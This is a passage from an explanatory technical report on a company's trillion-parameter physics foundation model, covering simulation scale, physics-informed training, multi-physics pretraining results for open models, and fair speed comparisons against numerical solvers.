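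The solver computes three components of velocity, so one snapshot contains about 105 trillion values, 21 times the company's figure. It used 4,096 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes and took about 13 seconds per time step. This solver also relies on Fourier transforms, and the all-to-all exchanges they require took 8.6 of those seconds. A saved snapshot takes up about 280 terabytes, even though the program stores only two velocity components and calculates the third from them. To limit computing time, the researchers ran the full grid only in short bursts, starting from longer simulations on coarser grids, and averaged the results.

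Simulations of compressible flow, in which the density of a gas can change, have become larger still. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with more than 100 trillion grid points. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Reports Largest CFD Simulation Achieved on Frontier* (2025) describes a simulation of 1,500 rocket engines with exhaust at 14 times the speed of sound, and gives the earlier record for compressible flow as 10 trillion grid points. Each point has five values (density, energy and three components of momentum), so 100 trillion points hold 500 trillion values. Another version of the Wilfong paper has "1 quadrillion degrees of freedom" in its title, which at five values per point means about 200 trillion points.

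Wilfong and colleagues' solver updates each point from nearby ones, so processors mostly need to exchange only the data at the edges of their parts of the grid. The time per step stayed nearly constant as they added processors and enlarged the grid in proportion, up to all of Frontier's roughly 37,800 accelerators. To save memory, they replaced each shock with a smooth but very steep transition, which let them use simpler calculations that store only about 13 numbers per grid point.

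These comparisons favor the solvers because a solver holds little more than one moment at a time, while the company's model may have to hold the whole period at once. They also favor the company's model, because a solver can generate five trillion values with far fewer than 2,000 accelerators. Yeung and colleagues' program ran a grid with 2,048 points per side on a single Frontier node, which has four accelerators, at 4.1 seconds per step. At that speed, 582 steps take 40 minutes. If an engineer saved only every hundredth step, 582 snapshots would take about 66 hours. With three velocity components at each grid point, the snapshots would contain 15 trillion values in total.

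### Accuracy, speed and cost

A model can have a very long context length and still make poor predictions. A Fourier operator can use the same weights on a grid of any size, so even an untrained one could process five trillion data points on enough processors, but its output would be useless. Grady and colleagues used sharding to make training possible in their carbon dioxide test, but the error on validation examples stopped improving at about 40 percent. They still considered the predictions good enough to help choose storage sites.

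Context length doesn't determine speed either. DRIFT and the standard method produced identical results from the same input, but DRIFT was 38 to 64 times faster on the 128-point grid. The cost of a prediction depends on how long it takes and how many processors it uses. At an assumed price of $5 per accelerator-hour, a run on 2,500 accelerators would cost about $200 if it took a minute and $12,500 if it took an hour. According to Summify, the company reserves the five-trillion context for the most complex problems and uses lower resolutions for early designs, so a typical query should need much less computing.

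## Training from simulators and from the equations themselves

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but physics has no comparable stock of existing data. An engineer can put a few temperature sensors on a chip, but nobody has measured the temperature at a billion points inside one. Latent Space notes that open datasets in many areas of physics contain only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. The Simons Foundation gives the size of The Well as 15 terabytes. At two bytes per value, that would hold 7.5 trillion values, enough for only seven inputs of the size the company reports using in training.

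The shortage is worse in some fields than in others. Weather agencies have decades of records, and Latent Space reports that a few thousand samples are enough to predict disruptions in fusion plasmas. But models for these tasks each serve a single purpose, and the founders want one model that serves many. According to Summify, they also argue that scientific discovery involves the unknown, for which no data exists yet.

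In an interview that Summify's *Latent Space Podcast* dates to 4 September 2026, the founders said they compensate for the missing data by generating examples on demand with numerical solvers and by checking the model's predictions against the governing equations during training.

### Data from solvers

Kacmaz, Huerta and Haas (2025), in *Resolving Turbulent Magnetohydrodynamics*, describe a typical way of producing such data. They wanted a surrogate for turbulent plasma, an electrically charged gas whose motion and magnetic field affect each other. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of seven Reynolds numbers from 100 to 10,000. Lower viscosity gives a higher Reynolds number and stronger turbulence. They started each run from a random smooth pattern, solved the equations on a 128 × 128 grid for 1,000 time steps, and kept 26 snapshots. At each Reynolds number, they used 800 runs for training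 and the rest for validation and testing.

All 7,000 runs together hold about three billion values of each quantity. A single training input of a trillion values would be more than 300 times larger.

Solver data covers every grid point, has no measurement noise, and can include whatever conditions the engineer chooses. It also contains the solver's errors. Suppose a solver uses only 16 grid points for the heated ring from earlier, with α = 0.1. The exact second derivative of sin 3x is −9 sin 3x, but the solver's sum over neighboring points gives about −8 sin 3x, because the points are too far apart to capture the wave's curvature accurately. Even with tiny time steps, the solver therefore leaves wave 3 at 0.449 of its starting height at time 1, instead of the correct 0.407. A surrogate that reproduced this data perfectly would overestimate the wave's height at that time by about 10 percent.

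### A curriculum

The company also chooses the order of the training examples. Summify says the curriculum starts with simpler equations and lower resolutions, and contrasts this with the unfiltered "mess" of internet text. Such a curriculum might begin with the heat equation, then move to Burgers' equation, where waves interact, and later to three-dimensional turbulent flow.

Starting at low resolution saves a great deal of computing. If halving the grid spacing multiplies the work 16-fold, one run with 1,024 points per side takes as much work as 65,536 runs with 64. The model can learn the broad behavior from the small runs and need relatively few of the large ones. Neural operators suit this plan because they accept any grid. They can also learn from sources that run at different resolutions, such as weather and climate models. Anandkumar (2026) describes mixing resolutions in this way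 as a problem for standard networks.

The benefit of the ordering itself is less certain. Sakarvadia and colleagues got good results by training on a mix of resolutions, with mostly coarse data, which supports mixing resolutions but not any particular order. A network trained on coarse data can also learn to correct for false waves that disappear on a finer grid, and later stages would have to undo that. The company does not appear to have published a test of its curriculum against the same data in random order.

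### The physics loss

A governing equation can show that a prediction is wrong even when no solver has computed the right answer. For the heat equation, move everything to one side:

residual = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x²

The residual is zero wherever the prediction obeys the equation. Training with a physics loss then minimizes

loss = average (prediction − solver output)² + λ × average (residual)²

where λ is a number that sets how much the equation counts relative to the data.

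Suppose α is 0.1 and the ring starts with the profile sin x. The correct solution is e^(−0.1t) sin x, but an undertrained network predicts

u = e^(−0.2t) sin x

which cools twice as fast as it should. The time derivative of this guess is −0.2u. Its second derivative in space is −u, so the other term contributes +0.1u. The residual is −0.2u + 0.1u = −0.1u at every position and every moment. More generally, a guess that decays at rate b leaves a residual of (0.1 − b)u, so training can reduce the loss by moving b toward 0.1. The calculation never used the correct solution.

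Training on the equation alone is not enough, because u = 0 everywhere and 2e^(−0.1t) sin x also have a residual of zero. Training also has to fix the starting state and, in most problems, the conditions at the edges. Kacmaz and colleagues therefore used three loss terms, one each for the solver data, the starting state and the equation.

Summify calls this feedback dense, compared with the sparse human ratings that help train chatbots. A rating gives one score for a whole answer, while a prediction with a trillion data points has a residual at each of them. Neighboring residuals are often nearly the same, so together they give less information than a trillion separate corrections would, but they do show where the prediction is wrong and in which direction. Language models also learn from code and mathematics that a program can check, though such checks often return only pass or fail.

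### From one solution to many

Researchers first used this idea in physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. A PINN represents a single solution. It takes a position and a time and outputs the temperature, and training it amounts to solving the equation. It must be retrained for a rod with a different starting temperature profile. For this reason, Raonic calls PINNs useless for problems with many queries, and adds in the same tutorial slides that they converge poorly and may fail where the solution changes sharply.

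Summify's *Why Transformers Hit a Wall the Moment Physics Shows Up*, which covers Anandkumar's solo interview with Latent Space, reports that she called training on the equation alone potentially "hopeless" for turbulent problems that change over time. Solver data makes the training easier by giving the network complete solutions to learn to match.

Li and colleagues, who had introduced the Fourier operator, combined the two approaches in the physics-informed neural operator (PINO). It still learns a mapping from any starting state to its solution, but its training penalizes residuals as well as data errors. Since the residual requires no solver run, training can include starting states without data. Training can also evaluate the equation on a finer grid than the data uses.

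In a 2024 slide presentation, Anandkumar described a PINO that had training data on a 64 × 64 grid and predicted on a 256 × 256 grid. According to the slide, it "perfectly learns physical effects at all scales". A 64-point grid cannot represent waves with more than 32 cycles across it, so the training data lacked them, and the PINO's predictions of them had to come from the equation and the network's structure.

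Researchers commonly judge such detail by its energy spectrum, which gives the total strength of the waves at each scale. A prediction can match the spectrum and still put individual swirls in the wrong places.

Other tests have been less favorable. Kacmaz and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosofsky and others in which a PINO for two-dimensional plasma was accurate up to a Reynolds number of about 250, on grids of up to 256 × 256. Above 500, its errors in the small magnetic structures grew. In the tests described above, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding a physics loss worsened predictions across resolutions at every weight they tried.

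### Turbulent plasma and the diffusion model

Kacmaz and colleagues tried to get past this barrier with a two-stage method that adds a second network. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier trains AI to model cosmic storms* describes the work, which used the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer.

1. A PINO with eight Fourier layers and 32 channels predicts the plasma's evolution, treating time as a third axis beside the two of space. The prediction captures the large swirls but smooths out the small ones.
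2. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, receives this prediction together with random noise. It removes the noise in many small steps and leaves a version with fine detail added.

During training, the researchers added noise to solver output and taught the diffusion model to restore the original, with the PINO's prediction as a guide. The method depends on the PINO getting the large swirls right, because removing noise corrects small swirls better than large ones.

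*Resolving Turbulent Magnetohydrodynamics* reports that the combination reproduced the energy spectra of both velocity and magnetic field at Reynolds numbers of 1,000 and 3,000, even late in the simulation. At 10,000, it recovered only the fine magnetic detail and the large-scale shapes. *Magnetohydrodynamics Simulations* (2026) gives the relative errors.

| Reynolds number | PINO alone | PINO with diffusion model | Reduction |
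|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 10.3% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 39.1% | 20.5% | 48% |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the method makes predictions in seconds and cuts errors by more than half "even when modeling extreme turbulence", which slightly overstates the improvement in the second row. An error of 20 percent may be acceptable for studying the statistics of a turbulent plasma, but probably not for predicting exactly where a magnetic structure will form.

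These results matter for the company because the first-stage network missed the fine detail even though its training included the equation. The diffusion model learned that detail from solver data. Kacmaz and colleagues attribute the miss to a general weakness of neural operators at short wavelengths, so a different architecture might make better use of the same physics loss. The diffusion model's training doesn't penalize violations of the equation, so the detail it adds is realistic but may not obey the physics at each point.

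The researchers limited the study to two dimensions and to an incompressible plasma whose viscosity equals its magnetic diffusivity. They say the results don't extend to fully three-dimensional turbulence, the case many customers would need.

### Limits of the physics loss

The first difficulty is choosing λ. The data error is in degrees and the residual is in degrees per unit of time, so there is no natural way to weight one against the other. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds makes the residual 60 times larger and its square 3,600 times larger, even though the prediction hasn't changed. If λ is too small, the equation has almost no effect, and if it is too large, the network may learn a smooth solution that satisfies the equation but doesn't match the starting state.

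Even a well-chosen λ can't balance the different waves. Penn Engineering's *Optimization Challenges in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a seminar abstract, points out that derivatives amplify errors in short waves, the ones neural networks learn most slowly. On the ring, a steady error of 0.01 sin x contributes a residual of only 0.001 sin x, while an error of the same height in wave 30 contributes 0.9 sin 30x. After squaring, the error in wave 30 counts 810,000 times as much. Training can then focus mostly on short waves, which it corrects only slowly, and neglect a large-scale error that an engineer would notice immediately.

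The residual can also be hard to compute. On the 16-point ring, the neighbor rule gives the correct solution for wave 3 a residual of about −0.1u, so the physics loss would penalize that solution. Computing derivatives with waves avoids this on a ring, but not on an irregular mesh around a car. At a shock, the slope is effectively infinite, so the usual residual has no meaning.

Rounding adds another error on very fine grids. The common two-byte number format records a temperature near 50 degrees only to the nearest 1/32 of a degree. Computing the right side of the heat equation involves subtracting neighboring temperatures and dividing by the square of the spacing, which magnifies the rounding error. For a one-meter copper rod with 1,500 points, the false residual could reach about 15 degrees per second. Four-byte numbers are about 8,000 times more precise, but they take twice the memory,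 which is already the main obstacle at a trillion data points.

A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, either. Suppose a disturbance grows at a rate equal to its size. If it starts at zero, the correct value stays at zero, but a prediction that starts at zero with a residual of 0.001 at every moment reaches 22 by time 10. If disturbances faded at that rate instead, the error would never exceed 0.001. The residual is therefore a fairly good guide to accuracy for heat in a solid, where disturbances fade, but a poor one for turbulence, where they grow.

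All of this assumes the engineer has the right equation. If the material has α = 0.1 but someone enters 0.2, the wrong guess e^(−0.2t) sin x has a residual of zero, and training will push a correct model toward it. Underground energy exploration, one of the company's target markets, involves rock whose properties are largely unknown. In such cases, the model has to learn from measurements, and the equation can only narrow the possibilities.

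An exact fluid equation can be incomplete on a coarse grid because it contains products of velocities. If the velocity is 1 in half of a grid cell and 3 in the other half, its average is 2. The square of that average is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. A correct coarse prediction would therefore appear to violate the equation unless the training added a formula for the difference. This complicates a curriculum that begins at low resolution.

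### Can the model improve on its training data?

Summify reports that checking predictions against the equations lets the company's model improve "beyond the quality of the initial training data". The ring example shows that this is possible. The 16-point solver left wave 3 at 0.449 of its height, while the correct figure is 0.407. Suppose a network trains on that solver's data from time 0 to 1, has a physics loss with exact derivatives, and can adjust only the wave's decay rate. It settles at about 0.435 with λ = 0.1 and about 0.414 with λ = 1. The second result is slightly closer to the correct figure than the 0.417 from rerunning the solver on 32 points.

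The data term pulls the network toward the solver's error, so the network doesn't reach 0.407. If the physics loss used the same neighbor rule as the solver, its residual would be zero at 0.449, and it would reinforce the error. A model can be more accurate than its training data only if the physics loss is more accurate than the solver that produced the data.

The equation can also fill gaps in the training data. In the earlier example, a network whose training profiles never included wave 7 could not learn its multiplier. With a physics loss, the network can learn it from an invented profile that contains wave 7, because only a multiplier of e^(−4.9), about 0.007, satisfies the equation at time 1. Covering new starting states this way is probably the most useful form of self-improvement, because it needs no further solver runs and doesn't depend on the model recovering detail finer than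 its data.

The published evidence on turbulence is mixed at best. Anandkumar's 64-to-256 result supports the claim, but the tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues and the first-stage plasma results count against a strong version of it. The equation contains the missing information in principle, since a conventional solver finds the solution from the same equation. It is an open practical question whether training can extract that information with less computing than a solver, and better training methods or larger models may change the answer. A direct test would train the company's model with and without the physics loss, then compare both versions with a solver run at a finer resolution than anything in the training data.

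### A trillion parameters

The model's reported trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Training usually also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes. That is about 3 percent of the 512 terabytes estimated earlier for the values inside a four-layer, 64-channel network during training on a trillion data points. The size of each example is therefore a bigger memory problem here than the number of parameters, whereas in training a large language model, the weights and their corrections often take up a much larger share of the memory.

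A trillion-parameter network also needs more varied training data. The Well would supply about 7.5 values per parameter, and many of those values are nearly identical to their neighbors. A network that large could fit every training run closely and still give arbitrary outputs for inputs the runs don't cover. More solver data and a physics loss both reduce that risk. Training on several kinds of physics together might also reduce it, if they share enough structure.

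## One model for many kinds of physics

The founders report that one large model trained on several areas of physics outperforms equally large models trained on one area each. According to Summify, they chose areas that look different, including semiconductors, energy and aerospace, to test whether learning about one would help with another. They don't appear to have published error figures for this comparison or how much data each model was trained on.

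The finding concerns only the areas that the model trained on. People often run together three claims about physics foundation models:

1. Joint training makes a model more accurate on its training domains.
2. Joint training lets a model learn a new domain from fewer examples.
3. A jointly trained model can predict a new domain correctly with no further training.

A customer with an unusual material or device needs a model that works on it with little or no adaptation. Better accuracy on the training domains doesn't guarantee that.

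### What could carry over

Summify lists energy conservation and object permanence, along with causality, as principles that the model can learn from every area. Conservation has a standard mathematical form, which many equations share:

∂u/∂t + ∂F/∂x = 0

Here F is the flux, the amount of u that passes a point per unit of time. The amount in any stretch of the rod changes only if the flow in at one end differs from the flow out at the other. F is −α ∂u/∂x for heat, cu for smoke in a steady wind of speed c, and ½u² − α ∂u/∂x for Burgers' equation. All three systems are also local, since the flux at a point depends only on the value and slope of u there. A network that has learned this pattern from one system might not need to learn it again for the next.

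However, conservation alone narrows down a prediction very little. On the heated ring, total heat depends only on the average temperature, so conservation fixes only that average. A network could multiply wave 3 by any number and still conserve heat exactly.

Terms that recur across equations give a network more to reuse. The diffusion term α ∂²u/∂x² describes heat in metal, a chemical spreading through water, friction inside a fluid and electrons spreading through a semiconductor. On its own, it shrinks the wave sin kx by the factor exp(−αk²t). A transport term moves the wave without shrinking it. Suppose a network has learned diffusion from one system and transport from another, and now has to predict smoke that both spreads and drifts. With α = 0.1 and a drift of a quarter of a wavelength by time 1, the correct prediction for sin 3x is one effect applied after the other: diffusion shrinks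 it to 0.407 sin 3x, and transport shifts that to −0.407 cos 3x.

*Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) tests this kind of reuse. Its network has a separate part for convection, the term in the equations that describes fluid carrying itself along. The network learned incompressible flow faster when it started with a convection part already trained on compressible flow. But the researchers had separated the terms in advance, and a general model would have to learn the separation from data.

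### What could interfere

Different equations can turn the same starting state into different results. By time 1, heat conduction with α = 0.1 would turn the profile sin 3x into 0.407 sin 3x, while a current could turn it into −cos 3x. A network given only the starting profile can't distinguish the two cases. If it trains equally on both, it minimizes its average squared error by predicting the midpoint of the two results, which gives a relative error of 133 percent for the heat and 54 percent for the current.

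A second snapshot resolves this. If sin 3x has already become 0.407 sin 3x, the next profile is 0.165 sin 3x, and if it has become −cos 3x, the next is −sin 3x. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT), which is built on this idea. It receives no equation and infers the physics from four recent snapshots. Versions that received only one snapshot had the largest errors, and adding a second brought the biggest improvement. However, a solver has to compute those first snapshots before the model can start.

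Boundary conditions can be harder to infer. Suppose two rods start at 50 degrees throughout, one with insulated ends and one with its ends in ice water. The insulated rod stays at 50 degrees and the other eventually cools to zero, but early on they differ only near the ends, where a coarse grid could miss the change. Geometry also varies, but most of the open simulations Wiesner and colleagues used had no solid obstacles, so they generated four more datasets, most with obstacles or complicated walls.

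Units are a smaller obstacle because rescaling can remove them. Heat takes roughly two and a half hours to spread along a one-metre copper rod and about nine nanoseconds to cross a copper layer one micrometre thick. Both follow the same equation with α = 1 if distance is measured relative to the rod's length or the layer's thickness, and time relative to the spreading time. Rescaling the equations for a fluid also removes the units, but the Reynolds number remains, so a syrupy flow and a turbulent one are still different problems.

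The datasets also differ in size. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) describes a collection of eight in which the largest is 66 times the size of the smallest and would dominate training without a correction. Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues sampled each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025). That method would reduce a 66-fold imbalance to about eightfold.

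Interference occurs even between closely related problems. *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025) reports that training one network on several settings of the same equation, such as fluids with different Reynolds numbers, raised the average error by 80 percent compared with separate training. To reduce this interference, the paper's model has many small expert networks and uses only some of them for each input.

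In *AOT-POT*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they added 40 weights to a small network to mix its physical quantities before and after the main calculation. They trained these weights on one equation, froze them, and trained a new network around them. The error fell on the same equation, but it rose 22-fold when they moved the weights from compressible flow to shallow water, and 46-fold in the reverse direction. A fixed mixture that suits density, pressure and velocity probably distorts water depth. A shared model therefore needs some way to treat different systems differently.

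### The open models

Walrus comes from Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that includes the Flatiron Institute in New York. It is a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that takes several recent snapshots and predicts the next one. It groups neighboring grid points into patches, then alternates between comparing patches across space and comparing them across time. During a rollout, it shifts the data by a random amount before forming the patches and then shifts the prediction back, so errors from the patch edges don't build up in the same places.

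Its 19 training scenarios cover fluids and fluidlike systems, including merging neutron stars, sound waves and layers of the atmosphere, and involve 63 physical quantities. Michael McCabe, its lead developer, told the Simons Foundation that another field may have been handling physics for a while that is new to one group of users.

GPhyT was trained on 1.8 terabytes of two-dimensional fluid and heat simulations. Its Transformer predicts how fast each quantity is changing, and a simple solver step uses that rate to update the current state. GPhyT's designers supplied some of the structure that all these systems share by also giving the Transformer the slopes of every quantity. Without these inputs, the error in long predictions rose nearly tenfold.

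DPOT, which Anandkumar co-authored, uses Fourier layers instead of ordinary attention. AOT-POT builds on DPOT by keeping several parallel versions of the data inside the network and calculating from each input how to mix them. The mixing weights alone were enough to identify which of seven groups of training data an input came from, with 99.7 percent accuracy. The model has evidently learned to process the groups differently while sharing most of its weights between them.

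PDE-FM, by Soares and colleagues, combines patches with a summary of the longest waves and ends in a Fourier layer. Poseidon predicts a later state directly from a single snapshot and a time interval. *PhysiX* (Nguyen, Koneru and Grover, 2025) introduced the largest of these open models, also called PhysiX. The table gives the largest version of each model in the tests discussed here.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | How many times larger a trillion is |
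|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT | 12 datasets: fluids, shallow water, reacting chemicals | 122 million | 8,200 |
| AOT-POT | 12 datasets of the same kinds | 124 million | 8,100 |
| Poseidon | 6 datasets: compressible and incompressible flow | 158 million | 6,300 |
| GPhyT | 7 datasets: fluids and heat | 385 million | 2,600 |
| Walrus | 19 scenarios: fluids and fluidlike systems | 1.3 billion | 770 |
| PhysiX | Two-dimensional simulations from The Well | 4.5 billion | 220 |
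| PDE-FM | 12 datasets from The Well | Not reported | – |

### Accuracy on the training domains

PDE-FM had a lower error than the best single-dataset network on six of its 12 datasets and a higher error on the other six. Soares and colleagues report an average error score of 0.165, against 0.304 for the best competitor, a convolutional network called CNextU-net. Predicting the average value everywhere would score 1. PDE-FM's whole advantage in the average comes from two datasets. It scored 0.04 against CNextU-net's 0.67 on a fluid heated from below, and 0.03 against 0.81 on layers of fluid sliding past each other. Over the other nine datasets with results for both, CNextU-net did slightly better, averaging 0.153 against PDE-FM's 0.165. On one sound-wave problem, a Fourier operator trained on that problem alone had an error about 90 times smaller than PDE-FM's.

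Soares and colleagues list PhysiX's results on seven datasets, and it did better than the best single-dataset network on five of them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint training, because the joint models also have different designs and often far more parameters. Soares and colleagues also took the competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of training those networks themselves.

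AOT-POT has a stronger record. On all 12 of its datasets, its largest version beat the best of six networks trained on a single dataset each. Its smallest version, with seven million parameters, did so on eight. At the lowest viscosity in the Navier–Stokes tests, the largest version's error was 3.1 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for the best single-dataset network. However, the single-dataset networks had older designs, and this 12-dataset comparison doesn't include versions of AOT-POT trained on one dataset each.

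Their results include the Fourier operator trained both ways. One network with seven million parameters was trained on all 12 datasets, while separate networks with half a million parameters were trained on one each. The joint network did worse on eight of the 12, despite being 14 times as large as each separate network. Its error was much lower on reacting chemicals (3.2 percent against 12 percent) but much higher on a fluid-flow collection (2.7 percent against 0.8 percent).

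This is the closest open match to the founders' comparison, and it goes against their finding. But seven million parameters may be too few for a dozen problems. Larger versions of GPhyT, DPOT and AOT-POT were generally more accurate than smaller ones, and a trillion-parameter network may have enough capacity to keep the domains from interfering with one another.

Fine-tuning the largest version of AOT-POT, which means training it further on a particular dataset, lowered its error on 11 of the 12 datasets and more than halved it on seven. A customer who cares about one domain might therefore still want a specialized version, even if joint training gives that version a better starting point.

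GPhyT's results aren't evidence for or against the founders' claim, because Wiesner and colleagues trained every competing model on the same mixture. GPhyT's median squared error was about one-seventh that of DPOT, the next best model, which is about a 2.6-fold difference in ordinary relative error. A standard convolutional network also beat Poseidon and another specialized multi-physics model, which suggests that design and training matter a great deal in these comparisons.

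### Learning a new domain from fewer examples

The evidence that pretraining makes adaptation easier is better, because researchers can compare a pretrained network with an identical one trained from random weights. Lv and colleagues did this on four tasks outside the training data. The table shows the errors of the 30-million-parameter versions.

| New task | DPOT from scratch | DPOT pretrained | AOT-POT from scratch | AOT-POT pretrained |
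|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional turbulence at high resolution | 16.8% | 12.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow | 26.9% | 25.4% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Steady-state problems | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Chaotic flow with a steady driving force | 14.6% | 8.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Pretraining helped every time. It also reduced the data needed for a wave problem unlike the training sets, where the pretrained AOT-POT had an error of 16 percent with 32 examples, about what the version without pretraining reached with 128. But on all four tasks in the table, AOT-POT trained from scratch beat the pretrained DPOT, so the better design helped more than pretraining did.

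Walrus has some independent support here from Park and colleagues' rollout benchmark, where it was among the best models after fine-tuning on small datasets.

Transfer also works within a narrower family of equations. *RD-JEPA* (2026) pretrained a network on five equations for reacting and diffusing chemicals, then adapted it to three others using a few simulations of each. An identical network trained from scratch on the same examples for the same number of updates performed worse. *Towards Universal Neural Operators through Multiphysics Pretraining* (Masliaev, Markov and colleagues, 2025) also reports successful transfer, including to problems with additional variables.

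Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, found the opposite in a controlled test. They pretrained a Fourier operator on one-dimensional equations, fine-tuned it on Burgers' equation, and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. With 16 training simulations of Burgers' equation, the pretrained network's error was 18.6 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining gave no clear benefit even with a single simulation, and it also hurt performance on two other equations.

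Farazpay and Bora also pretrained a network on an invented rule that transformed smooth inputs consistently but had no connection to physics. This pretraining had little effect either way, so related physics was worse preparation than made-up data. They suggest that pretraining can leave the weights at a poor starting point for learning the new equation. They used only a few source equations, and they don't claim that the result holds for large models with varied training data.

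However, a small model with narrow training can compete with larger, more broadly trained models when adapting to new problems. SPUS is a convolutional network with 36 million parameters, trained only on compressible flow. In *SPUS*, Siddik, Oyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it, DPOT and Poseidon on 128 simulations of each of six new problems. SPUS was roughly level with Poseidon overall and beat DPOT on all six, including three with incompressible flow, which DPOT had seen in training and SPUS had not. DPOT was at a disadvantage, though, because it expects ten snapshots and the tests supplied only one. The comparison also didn't include a version of SPUS trained from scratch.

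Fine-tuning a pretrained model still requires some data from the new domain. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned on sparse or noisy data may make predictions that look typical but are physically impossible. Adding a physics loss during fine-tuning could help if the engineer knows the equation that governs the new domain.

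### Predicting a new domain without adaptation

GPhyT is the only one of these models with a substantial test on unfamiliar systems and no fine-tuning. It inferred new boundary conditions from the snapshots well enough to beat every competitor by a wide margin. It also produced plausible pictures of supersonic flow around an obstacle and a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas, which Wiesner and colleagues call completely new physics.

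"Completely new" is a generous description of these systems. The Euler equations govern both the supersonic flow and the shock waves in GPhyT's training data, which also included slower flows around obstacles. The gas layer follows the same equations with one added term for cooling. The model therefore had to combine familiar elements and handle a small addition, much as with the drifting smoke. Both are smaller steps than going from fluids to electromagnetism.

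Accuracy was also low. Over 24 steps on the unfamiliar systems, only GPhyT's overall median error stayed below that of predicting the average value everywhere. Wiesner and colleagues say that none of the models can replace a solver, even on familiar physics, and that engineering use would require improvements of several orders of magnitude.

The tests of PDE-FM and AOT-POT don't add to this evidence. Soares and colleagues tested PDE-FM only on the datasets it trained on. Lv and colleagues call AOT-POT's results before fine-tuning "zero-shot", but those results are also for datasets in its training mixture.

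### Separating shared physics from extra data

A joint model is trained on more data in total than a single-domain model, and this alone could make it better. The founders compared equally large models, which could make the comparison less fair, because a trillion-parameter network trained only on chip simulations might overfit. Adding simulations of wind or rock could help merely by reducing this overfitting, as random noise sometimes does. A smaller network trained on chips alone might do as well as the joint model.

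A fair test would keep the model's design and the amount of computing fixed and change only the training data. For example, if the company had 10,000 chip simulations, it could train four versions of the model and test them all on new chip designs.

| Training data | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chip simulations | The single-domain baseline, trained at several sizes to find the best |
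| The same 10,000, plus 20,000 from energy and aerospace | The joint model |
| The same 10,000, plus 20,000 from an invented rule with no physics | Measures the benefit of extra data of any kind |
| 30,000 chip simulations | Measures the benefit of more data from the same domain |

If the joint model beats both the best baseline and the version with invented data, shared physics is the likely reason. If it only matches the version with invented data, the physics in the other domains did not help. The version with 30,000 chip simulations shows whether a company that wants better chip predictions should just run more chip simulations. Fine-tuning all four models on a domain none of them has seen would test in the same way whether joint training makes adaptation easier.

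All the versions would also need the same physics loss. In Farazpay and Bora's experiments, adding a physics loss cut the error on Burgers' equation to about a third of the lowest error achieved with generic methods against overfitting, but on very coarse grids it made the error five to six times larger. An effect of that size could easily hide a benefit from joint training or be mistaken for one.

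## Accuracy and speed compared with conventional solvers

An engineer who already has a numerical solver will switch to a model only if it gives accurate enough answers with less computing, however many kinds of physics it covers. Published speedups range from less than twofold to a millionfold, and much of the difference comes from how researchers made the comparison.

### What makes a comparison fair

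A solver runs faster on a coarser grid, but its results are less accurate. For a typical two-dimensional flow, going from 256 points per side to 64 cuts the work about 64-fold. Comparing only the running times of the two runs would hide the loss of accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, warn against this mistake. Their first rule is to compare a network and a solver at equal error or equal running time. This usually means coarsening the solver's grid until the solver is no more accurate than the network.

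Their second rule is to choose an efficient solver for the problem, which takes expertise. For example, they checked a network that was reportedly up to 12 times faster than multigrid, a method that uses a series of coarser grids to speed up the solution on a fine one. Multigrid is excellent for large steady-state problems, but these were small. Multigrid had taken 90 to 425 milliseconds, while a direct method took 0.2 to 12 milliseconds on grids of almost the same size.

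Speed comparisons also depend on hardware. Networks run much faster on graphics processors (GPUs), but some solvers don't, so McGreivy and Hakim ask researchers to justify their choice of hardware. They also advise caution when comparing a network trained for one narrow problem with a general-purpose engineering package, which gives up some speed to handle many problems reliably.

### The break-even point

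A fair comparison also counts the computing that goes into a model before its first prediction. The model starts to save computing after

number of runs = (data cost + training cost) / (solver cost per run − model cost per run)

In the 2020 Navier–Stokes test described earlier, generating the data and training the network took 12 hours (43,200 seconds). Each run then took 0.005 seconds with the network, compared with 2.2 seconds with the solver. The network saved 2.195 seconds per run, so it made up for the initial 12 hours after about 19,700 runs (43,200 / 2.195), fewer than the 30,000 the researchers needed.

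But the 2.2-second solver was much more accurate than the network. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison at equal accuracy, using a more efficient method on a grid of just 7 × 7 cells, each of which stored several numbers. On a laptop, their solver took about 0.035 seconds, seven times as long as the network on its GPU. This raises the break-even point to 43,200 / 0.03, or 1.44 million runs. The solver would have finished the 30,000 runs in about 18 minutes, while training and running the network would have taken nearly 12 hours longer.

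The break-even point rises so much because the two solvers in the formula need different amounts of computation. The training data has to come from an accurate solver, but the model only replaces a faster solver that is as inaccurate as the model.

In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Roberts and colleagues (2026) use this number of runs as their main measure of a network's value. They tested several networks on two-dimensional problems, including flow past multiple obstacles. The networks were more worthwhile on harder problems, such as those with higher Reynolds numbers or longer rollouts. That is encouraging for a company whose customers have large three-dimensional problems.

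### The 2024 review of weak baselines

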